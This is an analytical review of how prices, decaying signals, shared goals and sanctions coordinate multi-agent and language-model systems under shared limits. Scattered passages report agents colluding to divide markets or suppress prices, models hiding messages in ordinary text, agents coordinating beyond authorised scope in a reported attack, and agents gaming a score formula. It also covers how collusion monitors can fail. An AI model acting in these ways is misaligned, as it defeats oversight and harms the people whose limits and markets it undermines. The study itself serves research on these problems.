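The shared constraint in this model is x₁ = x₂, and the gap measures how far the agents violate it. S is a running total of past gaps that decays each round. With γ at 0.5, a gap counts half as much one round after it enters the total, and a quarter as much after two.

The price rule for the capacity of 12 also added up violations, but without a leak. Suppose agent 1 pays a price of 2βS per unit of x₁, because raising x₁ widens the gap, and agent 2 receives the same price per unit for raising x₂. If each agent moves in the direction the payment favours, at a speed set by η, they follow Grassi's equations. S is therefore a decaying shadow price, up to the factor 2β. It can be negative because the agents can violate an equality in either direction.

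Without decay, the determinant is 1 + 4ηβ², which is above 1 for any positive β and η, so the gap always grows eventually. Slower reactions only delay this. The ordinary price rule needed no decay because the agents' diminishing values limited their movement. Grassi's agents have no such values and keep moving as long as anything pushes them. Suppose each agent also had a preferred amount and was pulled toward it with strength k per unit of distance. The system would then be stable even without decay if 4β² < k and the steps were not too large.

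Relying on decay instead has a cost when the right price is not zero. Suppose a tenth of the price in the running example fades each round:

new price = 0.9 × old price + 0.05 × (total use − 12)

The price can hold steady only if total use stays far enough above the limit of 12 to replace what fades. It settles at 0.46, with total use at 12.93. If only 1 percent fades, total use is 12.10, still above the limit. Grassi's model avoids this error because its agents have no reason to differ, so the right price for agreement is zero.

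The queue on a network link is also a trace agents leave. It drains by a fixed amount per hour, whereas a scent fades by a fixed fraction. The queue can therefore keep average traffic at the limit, which a fading scent cannot do.

### What the memory model establishes

Grassi claims that, in general, no fixed objective over the agents' actions can describe a system with this kind of memory. In the example, the agents take 8 and 4 in both round 0 and round 1, but the push on agent 1 is zero in round 0 and −2 in round 1. A fixed function of the two amounts has only one slope at that point, so it cannot produce both pushes.

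The claim is correct but less striking than it may seem, because it applies equally to ordinary prices that adjust over time. Low and Lapsley's link prices can differ at two moments when the senders' rates are the same, yet the whole scheme solves one fixed problem. A single quantity also tracks progress in Grassi's example if it includes S. That quantity, S² − Sd + d², falls by exactly a quarter every round, from 16 to 12, 9 and 6.75. Grassi accepts that such functions can exist and limits the claim to objectives that leave out the stored state.

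The paper's evidence comes from simulations that tested whether agents reach agreement, not whether they stay within a capacity limit. In the largest, a million agents converged until the variance of their actions was about 10⁻¹⁴. But agents can agree and still exceed a limit together. In the equations above, one agent always gains exactly what the other loses, so their total never changes. If both agents started at 10 units, the gap between them would be zero and their total would stay at 20, even if the limit were lower.

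The simulations also seem to include a force that the stated equations leave out. A constant total would give the system an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so one pattern of change would neither grow nor shrink, but the three eigenvalues Grassi reports for the baseline are 0.177, 0.723 and 0.900. The appendix mentions "damping" coefficients for the agents, which would explain the difference if they pull each agent back towards zero. Such a pull would bring the agents together even without a signal, so their quick convergence is weak evidence for the effect of the memory.

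### Language models repairing a schedule

Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, tested coordination through traces on a scheduling task limited by the number of rooms and the hours in a working week. Language-model agents had to fit 20, 40 or 60 meetings into three or five rooms over five days without double-booking anyone. Some meetings were already scheduled at the start.

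The shared schedule served as the environment. Rodriguez divided it into 20 blocks of two hours and gave each block a "pressure", a score that rises with empty slots, double-booked people and uneven use of the rooms. Each round worked as follows:

1. Agents picked blocks with high pressure. For each one, a model received the block's current schedule and a list of unplaced meetings that might fit, and proposed a new schedule for the block.
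2. A program tested each proposal on a copy of the schedule.
3. The program applied the best proposals that lowered the pressure and discarded the rest.

The agents exchanged no messages. Each block had a "fitness" score that rose after a successful change and then faded. This fading served as evaporation, so that agents would eventually look at the block again.

Rodriguez compared this method with four others, running 270 trials of each of the five. In the conversation method, one agent chose a block, a second proposed changes and a third criticised them. In the hierarchy, a single agent always worked on the block with the highest pressure. The last two methods went through the blocks, one in a fixed order and the other in a random order, and accepted any change in the right format. A trial counted as solved if, within 50 rounds, every meeting was scheduled and nobody was double-booked.

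| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All trials | Tokens per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure field | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 48.5% | 617,000 |
| Conversation | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% | 161,000 |
| Hierarchy | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 38,000 |
| Fixed order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 46,000 |
| Random order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 46,000 |

### When local repairs add up

A repair to one block could make others worse. Rodriguez calls a system aligned if every change that lowers the pressure of its own block also lowers the total. A weaker condition, bounded coupling, requires that a change to one block alters the pressure of any other block by at most ε. With n blocks, a change that lowers its own block's pressure by δ is then sure to lower the total if

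δ > (n − 1) × ε.

Suppose there are 20 blocks and ε is 0.1. A change to one block can raise the combined pressure of the other 19 by as much as 1.9. A repair that lowers its own block's pressure by 2.5 therefore lowers the total by at least 0.6, but one that lowers it by only 1 might raise the total by as much as 0.9. The more blocks there are, the larger each repair has to be to guarantee that the total falls.

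In the experiment ε was zero, because each block's score counted only what was inside that block. Each accepted change lowered the pressure by at least 1 unit, and schedules started with an average pressure of 12.7, so an average schedule could take at most 12 such changes. Rodriguez's convergence theorem uses this reasoning to limit the number of rounds, but it counts only rounds in which the program accepts a change. It does not limit how long the models may go without finding an improvement, and the pressure fell in only 1,160 of 9,873 rounds.

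Low block scores also do not guarantee a complete schedule. Whether a trial succeeds depends on the number of unplaced meetings, which counts toward the total score but not toward any block's score.

### Did fading help?

In a separate test on easy problems, the full method solved 29 of 30 schedules. Without decay it solved 26, a difference Rodriguez reports as not statistically significant (p = 0.35). When decay, the pause after each change, and the examples of past successes were all switched off, the method still solved 27. These features therefore explain little of its lead over the other methods, at least on easy problems.

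The theoretical case for decay is incomplete too. Rodriguez argues that decay lets the system escape from a poor schedule that no single repair improves. In the formal model, however, blocks become active because of their pressure, which depends on their content, not their fitness. Even if decay makes agents look at a block again, the program still rejects any change that does not lower the pressure. The system therefore cannot accept a worse schedule on the way to a better one, unlike ants, which can leave a good path for a worse one while they explore.

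### How even was the comparison?

The pressure-field method used about 16 times as many tokens per trial as the hierarchy and nearly four times as many as the conversation. It worked on several blocks in each round, while the other methods worked on one. Rodriguez regards working on one block at a time as an inherent drawback of central control, because a manager would need extra rules to run several workers at once. But a manager could assign different blocks to different workers and use the same program to test their proposals. A fairer test would give every method the same number of proposals or tokens. The pressure-field method's lead over conversation shrinks to 12 percent when measured by tokens per solved schedule.

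The hierarchy also retried the same block whenever a proposal failed, because that block still had the highest pressure. In 180 of the 270 trials, it made no successful change in 50 rounds. A rule to try another block after a few failures might have prevented much of this. Rodriguez attributes part of the hierarchy's poor result to the overhead of planning and delegation, but this version had no separate manager and workers, and it used the fewest tokens of any method.

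The pressure-field program also measured whether a proposal improved the schedule, while the conversation method relied on a small language model's approval. The pressure-field method increased randomness when progress stalled, while the models in the conversation used a fixed level. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of traces from the benefits of parallel attempts, exact checking and more varied proposals.

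Using the pressure-field method, one agent solved 25 of 30 easy problems, two agents solved 28, and four solved 25. Rodriguez presents this as evidence that the method scales without extra coordination overhead. The single-agent result also shows that most of the success on easy problems did not require coordination between agents.

On hard problems, the reported average final pressure was 2.48 under the pressure field and 88.0 under the hierarchy. This advantage cannot be right as reported, because the appendix gives the highest starting pressure as 42 and the hierarchy accepted only changes that lowered the pressure. The final and starting pressures are probably on different scales.

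All the methods used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. Rodriguez expects larger models to raise every method's success rate without changing the ranking. But the ranking might change, because the hierarchy failed when its model could not improve the hardest block, and a stronger model might have improved it. The experiment also did not compare the methods with an ordinary scheduling program. It would be easy to repeat, since the code is public and Rodriguez estimates that all the tests take about nine hours on one consumer graphics card.

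### A shared objective in small pieces

Rodriguez describes the agents as working without a coordinator, but they all serve one objective, the total pressure, which is a formula the designer wrote. For the parts scored by block, it is the sum of the blocks' scores. Rodriguez points out that an aligned system is a potential game, with total pressure as its potential. Unlike the three agents who share 12 units, these agents have no competing aims for a signal to reconcile. The main difference from a team with an openly shared goal is that each model works on one block and never receives the total.

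The method also has a central program that compares all the proposals and decides which to apply. This program, rather than the agents' incentives, keeps harmful changes out of the schedule. Rodriguez counts coordination overhead as constant because the agents send one another no messages, and lists the work of sorting proposals separately.

Its protection is only as good as the pressure formula. Rodriguez gives the example of agents that improve code under a penalty for complexity. They might split the code into so many small functions that it becomes harder to read even though the score improves. In the scheduling task, an agent with its own aims could exploit a similar gap by claiming the most popular hour for its own meeting. The program would accept the change as long as it filled an empty slot without double-booking anyone.

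## Learning agents and language-model agents under shared limits

The three agents sharing 12 units knew their own values and could work out the best response to any price. Many programs instead learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, so they respond to a new price slowly and imperfectly. Agents built on language models can also discuss a shared limit, write rules about it and agree to evade it.

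### A cap becomes a charge on reward

In constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at the same time to increase a reward while keeping a shared quantity, such as total use or the number of collisions, under a cap. Each program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Training consists of many episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and the cap normally applies to the expected value of that quantity per episode.

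The Lagrangian turns the cap into a charge, as it did for the capacity of 12. The programs learn from

reward − λ × cost,

where the multiplier λ is the price per unit of cost. It follows the earlier price rule, with one update after each episode.

λ has to move more slowly than the policies, because the cost in early episodes comes from agents that have not yet adapted to the current charge. Suppose the three agents each close only a tenth of the gap to their best amount in every round, starting from 1, 2 and 3 units at a price of 1. With a step of 0.05, which worked well when the agents responded at once, the price keeps falling while they are still learning to take more, and it reaches zero in round 6. By then total use has passed 12, and it peaks at 15.8 in round 9. A step of 0.001 avoids the overshoot, but the agents need well over a hundred rounds to approach 12.

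The update rule also explains why the usual guarantee covers averages. Every episode changes λ by the step times the excess, so the excesses of all episodes add up to at most

(final λ − initial λ) / step.

If λ ends 0.5 above its starting value and the step is 0.01, the total excess is at most 50 units. Over 1,000 episodes, that averages at most 0.05 units per episode, and this bound keeps shrinking with more episodes as long as λ stays bounded. But episodes below the cap offset those above it, so the guarantee does not prevent an overload from tripping a circuit breaker. Within a single episode, low usage most of the time can likewise offset a brief spike.

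### Splitting a constraint into pairs

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a single program cannot learn the value of each one. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the team as a collection of pairs. Three agents form 3 pairs and ten agents form 45.

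For each pair, a neural network estimates two scores for every combination of the two agents' actions. One predicts future reward. The other predicts how well the pair will respect the constraint, and is negative if the agents are likely to collide. The same network serves all pairs, so a larger team needs no additional networks. The agents then rank actions by

reward score + λ × constraint score.

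If action A has scores of 10 and −5 and action B has scores of 9 and −1, A is better when λ is below 0.25 and B is better when λ is above 0.25. The network learns the two scores separately, so a designer can change λ without retraining it.

The scores are not fully consistent with each other. The constraint score assumes that agents will ignore the charge at every later step, but in operation they account for it each time. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues expect this mismatch to make agents more cautious than necessary. They acknowledge that it also means their convergence theorems do not strictly apply to the agents' actual behaviour.

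An agent's best action for one pair may be a poor one for another. To resolve such conflicts, the agents exchange messages using a method called Max-Sum. In each pair, an agent tells its partner how well each of its actions would suit its other pairs. Combining this report with the pair's scores gives the best result that each of the partner's actions could bring in that pair. After several rounds, each agent adds up these results over all its pairs and picks the action with the highest total. Ten agents with 25 actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions, but ten rounds of messages take only about 280,000 operations. With three or more agents, the pairs form loops, so messages can circulate without settling. Damping the messages helps, but the agents may still miss the best joint action.

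The method is still partly centralized. The agents train on difference rewards, which require every agent's position. Each agent adjusts its own λ after an episode, but the team acts on the average of these values, which some component has to compute.

Pairs also suit some limits better than others. A cap on average total use splits exactly, because each of the three pairs can count half of its two members' use. But pair scores can't isolate the event that trips a circuit breaker. If each agent takes either 1 or 5 units, the total exceeds 12 only when all three take 5, and no sum of pair scores can single out that case. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues suggest larger groups for such interactions, but scoring three agents together multiplies the number of combinations by 25.

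### What the charge achieved

The test task was Simple Spread, a standard simulation in which three to ten agents had to cover an equal number of landmarks without overlapping. The limit was zero collisions. The comparison included five other methods, three of which learn the values of actions. IQL does this without any coordination, QMIX combines the agents' values, and DCG uses a similar graph of pairs but has no separate constraint. The other two are MAPPO, which trains policies on a shared reward, and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier that stays fixed after training.

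| Agents | Method | Landmarks covered | Colliding pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pairwise method, λ = 0 | 47.6% | 0.0055 |
| 3 | Pairwise method, λ = 0.2 | 46.2% | 0.0037 |
| 3 | Pairwise method, λ = 1 | 17.5% | 0.0034 |
| 3 | DCG, best coverage | 24.2% | 0.0322 |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, fewest collisions | 10.0% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | Pairwise method, λ = 0.2 | 27.6% | 0.1074 |
| 10 | Pairwise method, λ = 1 | 21.8% | 0.0534 |
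| 10 | Pairwise method, λ = 2 | 12.2% | 0.0343 |
| 10 | DCG, best coverage | 22.4% | 0.2272 |
| 10 | MAPPO, best coverage | 17.4% | 0.0387 |
| 10 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 12.6% | 0.0247 |

With three agents, the pairwise method was clearly better than the others. Even without a charge, it covered nearly twice as many landmarks as DCG and had a sixth as many collisions, so most of its advantage came from how the agents learned and coordinated. A small charge removed a third of the remaining collisions with little loss of coverage. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 lowered coverage by 29 percentage points and hardly reduced collisions further.

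Amaya-Corredor and colleagues claim that their method covers at least as many landmarks as every rival at any given level of safety. Their averages do not support this for ten agents, where MAPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian each reached a combination of coverage and safety that their method did not match on both measures at any setting of λ. They also mention coverage of 70 to 82 percent for three agents, but the highest figure in their full results is 47.6 percent. Each result is an average over only two random seeds.

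At λ = 1, the chance that a given pair overlapped at a given step stayed between 0.11 and 0.19 percent for all team sizes. This is encouraging, but the researchers made the agents smaller in larger teams, by 37 percent for ten agents, which makes overlaps rarer. Total collisions per team still rose fifteenfold, to about one every 19 steps with ten agents.

No setting met the limit of zero collisions. The theory also does not cover this limit, because it relies on Slater's condition that some policy stays strictly within the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero collisions. During training, λ can therefore only rise until it reaches a preset ceiling. The researchers set λ by hand for the tests, so the results show how agents respond to a given λ but not whether the update rule can find the right value.

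Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also state that the total violation over K episodes grows no faster than √K. Their formula adds up the overruns without subtracting slack, so this would be a much stronger guarantee than one about averages. But the standard argument they sketch concerns how close λ comes to its best value, and that closeness does not bound the overruns. When two agents each valued a whole unit at 5, the price stayed close to the right level while use alternated between 0 and 2 forever.

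### Does talk keep a fishery alive?

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language-model agents can preserve a shared resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The agents share a pool of up to 100 units, and in each of up to 12 rounds they choose their harvests privately and simultaneously. The remaining units then double, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. The agents can talk freely between harvests, according to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

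Five agents can each take 10 units per round from a pool of 100 forever, because the 50 units they leave double back to 100. If each takes 11, the pool regrows to only 90, then 70, then 30 units, and the agents empty it in the fourth round. Each agent ends up with 39 units instead of the 120 it could have had by taking 10 per round for 12 rounds.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study sustained the resource, and the others fell short mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. Hardin's herdsman, by contrast, understands the damage but bears only a fraction of it.

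Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested what binding rules add to talk. Five agents shared a fishery with similar rules, and each needed 7 fish a round. If an agent fell short and had no savings, it left the game permanently. In one version the agents could only talk, while in the other they could also propose laws written as short Python programs. A checker tested each program before the agents voted on it, and laws that won a majority applied automatically in every later round. These laws could cap catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts and a shared treasury, or remove an agent.

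Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. A run succeeded if the community lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round (need: 35) | Talk only | Talk and binding laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining, with no slack overall | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five agents | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

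Talk alone preserved the community about half the time when fish were plentiful and almost never when they were scarce. Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21).

The agents struggled to pass the laws they wrote. Catch caps, a form of quota, made up 47 percent of the 2,171 proposals, and 35 percent of them passed. Laws passed only 1.6 percent of the time when the checker's preview named an agent that the law would remove. In the smallest fishery, four agents need exactly the 28 fish that the lake can supply, so removing one would have balanced the budget. Letting a single agent enact laws without a vote raised the success rate to only 15 percent, which was not a significant improvement.

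Rules that agents write for themselves can depend on the wording of the ballot as well as on the state of the resource. Rehm had models vote repeatedly on one removal law. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would come in a later crisis.

A treasury of 100 fish raised the success rate in the smallest fishery to 27.5 percent. Five agents there fall at most 7 fish short each round, so the treasury could have covered all 12 rounds, but the agents had to pass a law to distribute it. Rehm's measure of overshoot barely changed, from 57.7 to 57.3, which suggests that the agents ate from the treasury but did not become more restrained. Letting the models reason more before acting also raised success to 27.5 percent, but all eleven successful communities survived by removing members.

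Because agents could freely combine caps, penalties and transfers, the experiment does not separate their individual effects. It also did not include the strongest models available at the time, which may plan further ahead.

### When charges do nothing

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, tested explicit charges on agents that learn from rewards and don't use language models. In one task, agents repeatedly requested shares of a limited resource, and a scheduler trimmed the requests to fit the capacity, so the total allocated never exceeded the limit. An agent committed a violation when it received more than a set fraction of the maximum request, and it incurred a fixed penalty each time.

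Alqithami's framework extends this system to detect changes in behaviour, estimate which agents are responsible and intervene against them. The detector adds up how far each measurement exceeds its normal level plus some slack, and triggers an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. With a normal level of 12, a slack of 1 and a threshold of 5, three readings of 15 trigger an alarm because each adds 2, for a total of 6. The framework then imposes extra penalties on the agents it identifies or "patches" their policies with a small program that blocks the offending actions.

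Across 324 combinations of settings and two tasks, the median reduction in violations was 11.9 percent. In the standard version of the resource task, the violation rates were:

| Agents | Ordinary learners | Full framework | Extra penalties only | Patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 41.1% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| 50 | 75.4% | 62.6% | 75.4% | 62.7% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 63.4% | 70.8% | 63.0% |

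All of the improvement came from the patches. Without the step that identifies responsible agents, the framework did no better than ordinary learning, so the patches had to reach the right agents to help. With 500 agents, the full framework reduced violations by only 1.5 percent.

Charges had almost no effect. The ordinary learners already faced a charge of 0.2 per violation, and adding a Lagrange multiplier lowered their violation rate by less than one percentage point at every team size. The charges may have been too low. If a greedy share brings an agent 0.5 more than a modest one, a charge of 0.2 still leaves it 0.3 ahead. The learners may also have had too little time to respond, since each run lasted only 2,000 steps.

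A fixed rule that blocked greedy shares eliminated violations and produced slightly more total reward than any of the learning methods. Alqithami uses it as an ideal benchmark. Such a rule is also the better solution when a designer can define a violation exactly and block it in advance. Detection and patching are more useful against harmful patterns that nobody has foreseen. When some agents misbehaved deliberately, the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, far too slow to protect a circuit breaker.

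Alqithami also proves that if interventions cost more than an attacker can gain, the long-run share of violations stays below some value less than one. The guarantee is weak because a violation rate of 99 percent would satisfy it.

### Markets for whole populations of agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers prices on a much larger scale. The authors expect AI agents acting for many people and companies to trade with one another faster than humans can supervise. They call the resulting markets a "sandbox economy" and describe them by whether someone designed them and by their permeability, meaning how easily their effects spread to the human economy.

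One proposal for sharing resources builds on an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin devised to define a fair distribution. Every user's agent receives the same amount of a special currency and uses it to bid for computing power, data or priority in a queue. After the auction, no user should prefer another's purchases to their own.

For example, suppose three agents each receive 8 tokens to spend on 12 units of computing time and 12 priority slots. Agent 1 wants to spend a sixth of its tokens on computing time, agent 2 a third and agent 3 half. Computing time then costs 2/3 of a token per unit, and each priority slot costs 4/3 tokens.

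| Agent | Computing units | Priority slots | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

Both limits hold, and no agent envies another, because each could have bought either of the other bundles with its own tokens. If only computing were for sale, each agent would spend all its tokens on it and receive 4 units, and the total value would fall short of the best possible in the running example. Economists call this shortfall the price of fairness.

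Agents with equal budgets can still differ in capability. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that stronger AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. One person could also collect several budgets under false identities, so the proposal calls for proof that each account belongs to a different human.

The speed of agent markets is another danger. Tomašev and colleagues compare these markets to high-frequency trading, in which automated programs probably contributed to the sudden stock market crash of May 2010. A separate currency could contain such a crash within the sandbox, but the currency needs some connection to the outside economy to be useful. The proposal is conceptual, and its support for auctions comes from earlier studies, including small tests in which auctions with a self-contained currency worked well if agents considered the future cost of spending it.

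### Sanctions outside the model

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes making compliance the best choice for agents whatever their aims, because training may not reliably give them good ones. It uses a governance graph, a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised and how the system records evidence. While the agents operate, monitors compare their behaviour with the graph and apply rewards and sanctions.

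A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), tests the idea in a simulated Cournot market, where firms compete by choosing how much of each product to supply. Language-model agents can divide the products among themselves so that each faces less competition. In the experiment, agents divided the market less under enforced sanctions than when they had no rules or were only instructed not to collude.

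The comparison with written instructions matters because a prohibition is easy to issue but leaves the agents' payoffs unchanged. As with the announced division of 12 units, an agent that gains by disobeying has no reason to comply. The test covered one kind of market and one kind of collusion, which the designers knew in advance.

### Agents that learn to move the price together

The main objection to these market designs is that learning agents can use the same signals to collude. In the bidding scheme of Kelly and colleagues, the three agents pay 1, 2 and 3 for their shares of 12 units. If they instead paid 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, they would receive the same shares for a tenth of the price.

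A single agent could profit at first by breaking this arrangement. If agent 1 raised its payment to 0.5, it would receive 6 units instead of 2 and gain 0.70 in that round. But if the others then returned to competitive bidding, agent 1 would lose 0.46 per round compared with the low-payment arrangement, so two rounds of retaliation would more than cancel its gain. Agents 2 and 3 would lose from even one round of retaliation. Agents that interact repeatedly can discover this pattern through trial and error, without any explicit agreement.

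This scheme never hands out more than 12 units, so the limit still holds, but the signal no longer indicates how scarce the capacity is or whether more would be worth building. Under a posted price, collusion can threaten the limit itself. The agents could keep their total just below 12 until the price fell to zero. If their cooperation then broke down, each of the three would take 10 units, and the breaker would trip before the price could respond.

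In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs setting prices in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, the others punished it by temporarily lowering theirs, then gradually returned to high prices. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. This is consistent with collusion, although the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software.

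Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents divided markets without being told to, and others in which models hid messages in ordinary-looking text. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated outside their authorised scope in a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Designers can set a minimum price to limit what agents gain by colluding. With a floor of 0.4, the three agents must pay at least 4.8 for 12 units, so collusion saves them at most 1.2, instead of 5.4, compared with the right price of 0.5. As in permit markets, the floor leaves capacity idle when demand is truly low. A hard quota protects the limit whatever the price, but it does not stop agents from manipulating how the quota is shared.

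Collusion is hard to detect because a working signal also makes honest agents act alike. Alqithami proposes high mutual information between two agents' actions as one warning sign. But if the price rises from 0.5 to 0.6, honest agents all cut their use by a sixth at the same moment, and their actions become strongly related. A monitor therefore has to look for similarity that the price doesn't explain. Even then, two honest agents may act alike because they run the same model and make the same mistakes.

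## Signals compared with giving every agent the same goal

Agents that all want the same outcome don't need a charge to limit what they take. If all three agents wanted to get the highest total value from the 12 units, and each knew all three weights, each would work out the division (2, 4, 6) and take its own share.

Economists call a group of agents with the same goal a team. Marschak (1955) began with teams in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* because they are a particularly simple form of organisation. His later book with Roy Radner defines a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests, a definition quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2011). Radner (2018) adds that the members have common beliefs, control different decisions and may act on different information. Game theorists call this a common-payoff team because every agent receives the same payoff.

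Agents that all want to stay within the limit can still exceed it if their beliefs differ. Suppose agent 2 wrongly thinks that agent 3's weight is 1 instead of 3. It then calculates its own share as 12 × 2/4, or 6 units. The others take 2 and 6, so total use is 14, which is above the limit of 12.

### What a team has to find out

Suppose each weight can be 1, 2 or 3 and each agent knows only its own. The agents can agree on a rule beforehand but can't communicate afterwards. Since every combination of weights is possible, the largest amounts the rule allows the three agents can total at most 12. A larger amount is always worth more, so each agent might as well take its largest amount every time. The best rule is therefore a fixed quota of 4 units each. With the true weights this is worth 8.32, so without messages the shared goal does no better than equal quotas did.

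Agents that share a goal can reach 8.84 after one round of messages. Each agent announces its weight, which it has no reason to lie about, and takes its proportional share. The price rule needed several rounds and exceeded the limit along the way. However, the shared-goal task is this easy only because a single number describes each agent's value curve.

In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) asked how much a team gains from a single exchange of prices and demands. In their model, a resource manager knows the supply of a scarce resource, and each enterprise manager knows the conditions in one enterprise. The resource manager announces a price, the enterprise managers reply with the amounts they would demand, and everyone then acts. Each enterprise manager also makes a local decision, such as which production technique to use. The team's payoff is a weighted sum of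 the enterprises' outputs, with weights fixed in advance.

When output is a quadratic function of these decisions, the single exchange gives the same expected payoff as sending the resource manager full information about every enterprise. Only complete communication among everyone does better, because in the single exchange each enterprise chooses its technique without knowing the others' demands, which affect how much it will receive. The difference in payoff stays below a fixed bound no matter how many enterprises there are, while the gain from communicating grows at least in proportion to their number.

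A team can therefore use prices too, but only as information. Groves and Radner found that the managers' best decisions do not maximise profit at any price common to all enterprises. They picture the managers as computers that an engineer programs to serve the whole system, and do not address whether a manager with its own aims would follow the program.

Designing the best rules can also be difficult. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that simple linear rules are optimal when costs are quadratic and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, but Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time.

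### Learning from a common score

Agents that learn by trial and error from a shared score must estimate their own effect on a number that every agent affects. In an earlier example, agent 1 raised the system score by 0.12 when it cut its use from 3 units to 2. Suppose every other agent independently adds random variation to the score with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the difference between the two actions' average scores to reach twice its standard error, agent 1 must try each action about 280 times if there are two other agents and about 13,750 times if there are 99. An agent that faces a posted price can instead compare actions by its own value minus its own bill, which the other agents affect only through the price.

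Companies face a similar choice when they pay employees. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) compares two schemes. Under profit-sharing, the head of the organisation must know only the total payoff, but everyone bears part of the loss when one employee performs badly. Paying a wage only to employees who made the right decision singles out the poor performer, but the head must know what the right decision was. Difference rewards involve a similar trade-off.

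### When something changes

The two approaches also handle newcomers, failures, indivisible choices and dishonesty differently. The figures below start from the division (2, 4, 6), except in the case with one indivisible unit.

| Event | Agents that follow a price | Agents that share one goal |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth agent with a weight of 2 joins | It takes 4 units at the old price, for a total of 16. The price then rises to 0.67 and the agents settle at 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 3. | The newcomer has to adopt the goal and everyone has to learn its weight. If this happens before it starts, the limit holds throughout. |
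| Agent 3 stops working | The price falls to 0.25 and the others take 4 and 8. | 6 units stay idle until the others learn of the failure. |
| Agent 3 gets stuck at 10 units | Total use is 16 until the price rises. At a price of 1.5, the others take 0.67 and 1.33. | Total use is 16 until the others learn of the failure. |
| Two identical agents both want one indivisible unit | No price can settle which of them takes it. | One message settles it, and neither has a reason to ignore it. |
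| Agent 1 secretly cares only about its own value | It can hold back to lower the price, which gains it about 0.01. | It can claim a weight of 3 and receive 4.5 units, which gains it 0.81. |

A price lets agents adapt to events they know nothing about, but usually only after total use has changed. Agents with a shared goal can prepare for a change if someone tells them about it, but they are easier to deceive because they have no reason to doubt one another's messages.

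### The case for signals

The argument for relying on signals instead of a common goal has four premises:

1. The agents will act for different people and organisations, with different aims.
2. A limit is easier to state than a complete common goal.
3. The agents respond to the signal.
4. The signal tracks the limit.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) note that most research assumes either agents with one objective or a single agent with a single principal. They consider these assumptions increasingly unrealistic for AI. If the agents belong to rival firms, nobody can give them all the same goal.

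Many systems, however, have a single owner. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model can give them all the same instructions, and may then not need to charge them for capacity. But agents with the same owner can still have different goals. Groves observes that employees far down a hierarchy may pursue their own objectives when its leaders cannot monitor them. Copies of a model can also come to pursue different goals, because they receive different instructions and accumulate different contexts, as the blog post *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* points out. A common goal is still a serious alternative to signals within one company, but usually not between companies.

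A capacity limit can be stated as one number, such as 12 units, whereas a complete goal must also specify how much each agent's benefit counts. People who disagree about that can still agree on a cap, although the cap may hide a similar judgement. A cable's capacity is largely a physical fact, but a cap on pollution reflects a view about how much harm is acceptable. Some limits, such as a rule against misleading the public, can't be metered, which leaves no measurement on which to base a price. Measurable limits are easier to specify than complete goals, but this alone doesn't favour signals, because a designer can also give a team a simple limit alongside an imperfect goal. Three agents told to weight everyone equally would take 4 units each and stay within the limit of 12.

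Some agents may ignore a price because they don't care about the charge or have found a way around it. Suppose 30 agents share 120 units and each can take up to 10. The price can still hold the limit if 11 agents ignore it, since they use at most 110 units, but 12 could use all 120. If more ignore it, a device that cuts off excess use can still protect the limit. A common goal requires more of agents than a price does, because each has to care about everyone's outcome, even when nobody is watching, and not just about its own bill.

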